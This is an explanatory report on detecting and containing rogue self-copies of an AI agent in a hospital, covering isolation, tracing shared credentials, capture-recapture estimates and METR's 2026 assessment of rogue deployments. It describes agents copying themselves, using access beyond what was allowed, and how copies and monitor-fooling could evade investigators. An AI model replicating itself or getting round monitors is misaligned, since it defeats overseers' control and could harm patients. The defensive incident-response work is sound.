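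An autoscaler can destroy the evidence on an isolated machine. Alert Logic, a security company, explains that the machine will fail its health checks, so the autoscaler will delete it unless staff first remove it from the group. The autoscaler may also start a replacement from the same image, and if that image contains the copy, the hospital gets another one. AWS's procedure instead puts the machine on standby within the group and adjusts the group's minimum size.

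Staff can also block only some of a machine's traffic. AWS's *Containment* distinguishes blocking traffic from a source, removing access, and blocking traffic to a destination. For a suspected client copy, staff could block only the route to the model provider. This would stop the agent from reasoning while other programs on the machine continued, but it would not stop commands the agent had already scheduled.

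Before isolating a system that might be vital, the hospital should test whether staff can manage without it. For example, they could run theatre scheduling from a different standby, or by telephone, for an hour on a quiet afternoon. If that works, they can isolate the suspect system and keep the saved settings ready.

Official guidance for critical infrastructure covers much longer periods. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to cut vital control systems off from all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly. Australia and international partners published more detailed advice in July 2026. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a summary of this advice for water utilities, recommends mapping every connection, removing dependencies that would break isolation,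 testing the isolation plan periodically and keeping a paper copy of it.

An agent that calls a hosted model also depends on the internet connection. If the hospital disconnected from the internet, any client copies inside would stop working, but so would the approved scheduling agent. Dormant copies would remain and could start working again when the hospital reconnected.

### Following one copy to others

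Copies of the same agent often have something in common, so a single confirmed copy gives investigators several ways to search for more.

| What copies may share | What to search for | What the search can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | Everything done with it, including the creation of new credentials | A copy that uses an unrelated stolen key |
| An image or snapshot | Every machine or container started from it, and every account that can read it | A copy assembled from separate files |
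| A memory store | Every identity that has read or written to it | A copy that took its own set of notes and never returned |
| A creation event | The identity that created the copy, and everything else that identity created | Events that are older than the log or that the provider never recorded |

Suppose the hospital confirms a copy, and the audit log shows that the maintenance agent's role created it on March 3. The same role created nine other resources that week. Seven match tickets, but a timer and a disk snapshot do not. The log shows that someone later used the snapshot to start a machine in a different account. That machine uses a new key, so investigators search for that key too. They continue until a round of searches finds nothing new.

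Investigators have to look for whatever created the copy and for anything the copy created. Palisade's experiment produced a chain of copies across three cloud providers, so the search may lead outside the hospital's accounts after one step. Investigators then need the other provider's help to continue.

Tracing also makes the original test's alarms more reliable, because copies are more common among related machines. Suppose 40 workloads share a credential or image with the confirmed copy, and four of them are copies. The same test would flag 3.8 copies and 0.36 harmless workloads on average, so about 91 percent of its alarms would be correct, compared with 2 percent across the whole organization.

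When a round finds nothing new, investigators have followed every link they can see. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises looking for signs of an intrusion on other potential targets as well as the known ones, and warns that a superficial search may let an incident continue indefinitely elsewhere. The five-country advisory lists places to look on each machine, including scheduled tasks, programs that start automatically and extra login keys.

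### Acting at once or mapping the copies first

Once investigators have found one copy, they must decide whether to remove it immediately or leave it running while they look for the others. In an advisory, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners warn against several kinds of hasty action. If staff reset one password, an intruder may switch to another, and if they block one address, the intruder can move to a new one and staff lose sight of the activity.

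Even experienced teams find it difficult to get the order right. MeriTalk quotes Jermaine Roebuck, an official at CISA, as saying that organizations have struggled for years to decide which steps to take and in what order. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced software that helps organizations draw up a plan from a database of countermeasures.

But NIST says that deliberately waiting can also be dangerous, because an attacker may gain more access or break into other systems. With AI copies, the danger depends partly on how fast they multiply. If each copy makes another every day, five become 40 in three days. If they are not multiplying, the risk is limited to what five copies can do in that time.

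This advice was about human intruders, and agents differ in ways that could favor either choice. An agent can respond within seconds at any hour, so removing only some copies may be riskier. But an agent that copied itself to keep a service running may not be watching for investigators, though it could still start a replacement whenever another copy stops responding.

Staff can often limit how far the copies spread before shutting them down, by first taking away their permission to create machines, snapshots and credentials. The five-country advisory allows for reducing an account's privileges when responders do not want to alert an attacker. An agent might notice its requests failing, but it would learn less than if a copy disappeared. Staff could then spend a few hours mapping the copies before revoking their credentials, disabling their timers and isolating their machines, all within a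 few minutes.

For most suspected copies in a hospital, this seems better than either extreme. If a copy is sending out patient records or changing drug orders, staff should stop it immediately and accept that other copies may then be harder to find. In either case, staff need to make their plans where the agent can't read them. The advisory recommends communicating outside the affected network, and the hospital should also avoid its ordinary email and ticket system if the agent can access them.

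### Why finding one copy is easier than finding all of them

Suppose there are five copies, and a search has a 60 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99 percent,

but the chance of missing at least one is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92 percent.

The same search is therefore very likely to reveal that the hospital has a problem, but very unlikely to find all five copies. To have a 95 percent chance of finding all five, the hospital would need about a 99 percent chance of finding each one. Five independent searches, each with a 60 percent chance of finding any given copy, would achieve this. Running the same search five times probably would not, because it would tend to miss the same copies each time.

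Both figures change when copies share traits. In the extreme case, all five copies use one credential, and the search finds either all of them or none. The table compares this with two less extreme cases.

| Assumption | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent copies, each with a 60 percent chance of discovery | 99% | 92% |
| All five found or missed together | 60% | 40% |
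| Equal chances that the copies are easy to find (90 percent each) or hard (30 percent each) | 92% | 70% |
| Independent search, after which any find gives a 90 percent chance of tracing each remaining copy | 99% | 19% |

In the middle two cases, the average chance of finding each copy is still 60 percent, but shared traits make both complete success and complete failure more likely. In the last case, tracing reduces the chance of missing at least one copy from 92 to 19 percent without improving the initial search.

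An agent could make its copies much harder to trace by giving each one a different credential, image and provider, but it would have to obtain each of these separately, and each attempt might leave a record. An agent that merely copied its folder to several machines would probably give every copy the same key.

### Estimating how many copies remain

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen, called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, then see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Investigators can do something similar with two sources of records. If one source finds *n*₁ copies, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

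*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

Suppose investigators find 12 copies through the hospital's audit log and 10 through the model provider's logs, with eight in common. The provider's logs led to eight of the 12 copies in the audit log, or two-thirds. If they also led to two-thirds of all the copies, the total is 15, since 10 is two-thirds of 15. Investigators have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different copies, so about one remains. With numbers this small, the standard error is a little over one copy, so 14 and 17 are both plausible totals.

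A small overlap makes the estimate much less stable. If only two copies appeared in both sources, the estimate would be 60, and one more match would reduce it to 40. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* used three sources of patient data, and their low overlap may explain the study's wide margin of error.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions for the method. The sources must be independent, investigators must match cases correctly, every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given source, and the population must not change. A search for copies may violate all four. For example, an audit log identifies a machine, while a model provider's log may show only a key and an address. If investigators miss that both entries refer to the same copy, *m* will be too small and the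 estimate too high. The population may also grow or shrink during the search.

The greater danger is an estimate that is too low, because a copy that is hard to see in one source is often hard to see in the other. Suppose there are 20 copies, ten busy and ten nearly dormant, and each source has a 90 percent chance of revealing a busy copy and a 10 percent chance of revealing a nearly dormant one. On average, each source reveals ten copies, with about eight in common. The formula then estimates a total of about 12, which is also about how many copies investigators have found, so the search appears complete even though about eight copies remain undetected.

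Copies that neither source can record have no effect on the estimate. If another five were stored in a stranger's account, *n*₁, *n*₂ and *m* would all stay the same. An estimate above the number already found is a good reason to keep searching, but an estimate that matches it doesn't show that every copy has been found.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can check whether the sources depend on each other. A third source helps if it covers something different. Lists of stored files, for example, can include dormant copies. But *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work that found no direct way to test whether sources are independent or whether all cases are equally likely to be found.

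The hospital could also test its search by having someone outside the investigation set up 20 harmless, approved copies without telling the investigators where they are. If the investigators found only 12, that would suggest the search misses about 40 percent of copies like these. Even if they found all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14 percent (the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval). At that rate, a search for five real copies would have about a 53 percent chance of missing at least one. Real copies may also be better hidden than the test ones.

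### METR's assessment of four AI developers

The best independent evidence on whether investigators could find and stop such copies at an AI company comes from METR's study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, summarizes METR's conclusion that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

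The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an opponent. METR also found that the most advanced models did their hardest reasoning in ordinary language, so monitors that read this reasoning would probably work.

One METR researcher, acting in place of an AI model, tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that the models of the time would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. That conclusion depends on companies being able to read a model's reasoning and doing so.

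METR's conclusion concerns what a company could find under "active investigation", not what it would notice in ordinary operations. OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face but did not treat them as signs of a wider problem. The conclusion is also limited to copies at "significant scale", so it does not rule out a single client copy with little traffic.

The result does not easily apply to a hospital, which may need help from two or three other companies to trace a single copy. METR also expected the developers' own position to worsen, writing that more robust rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".
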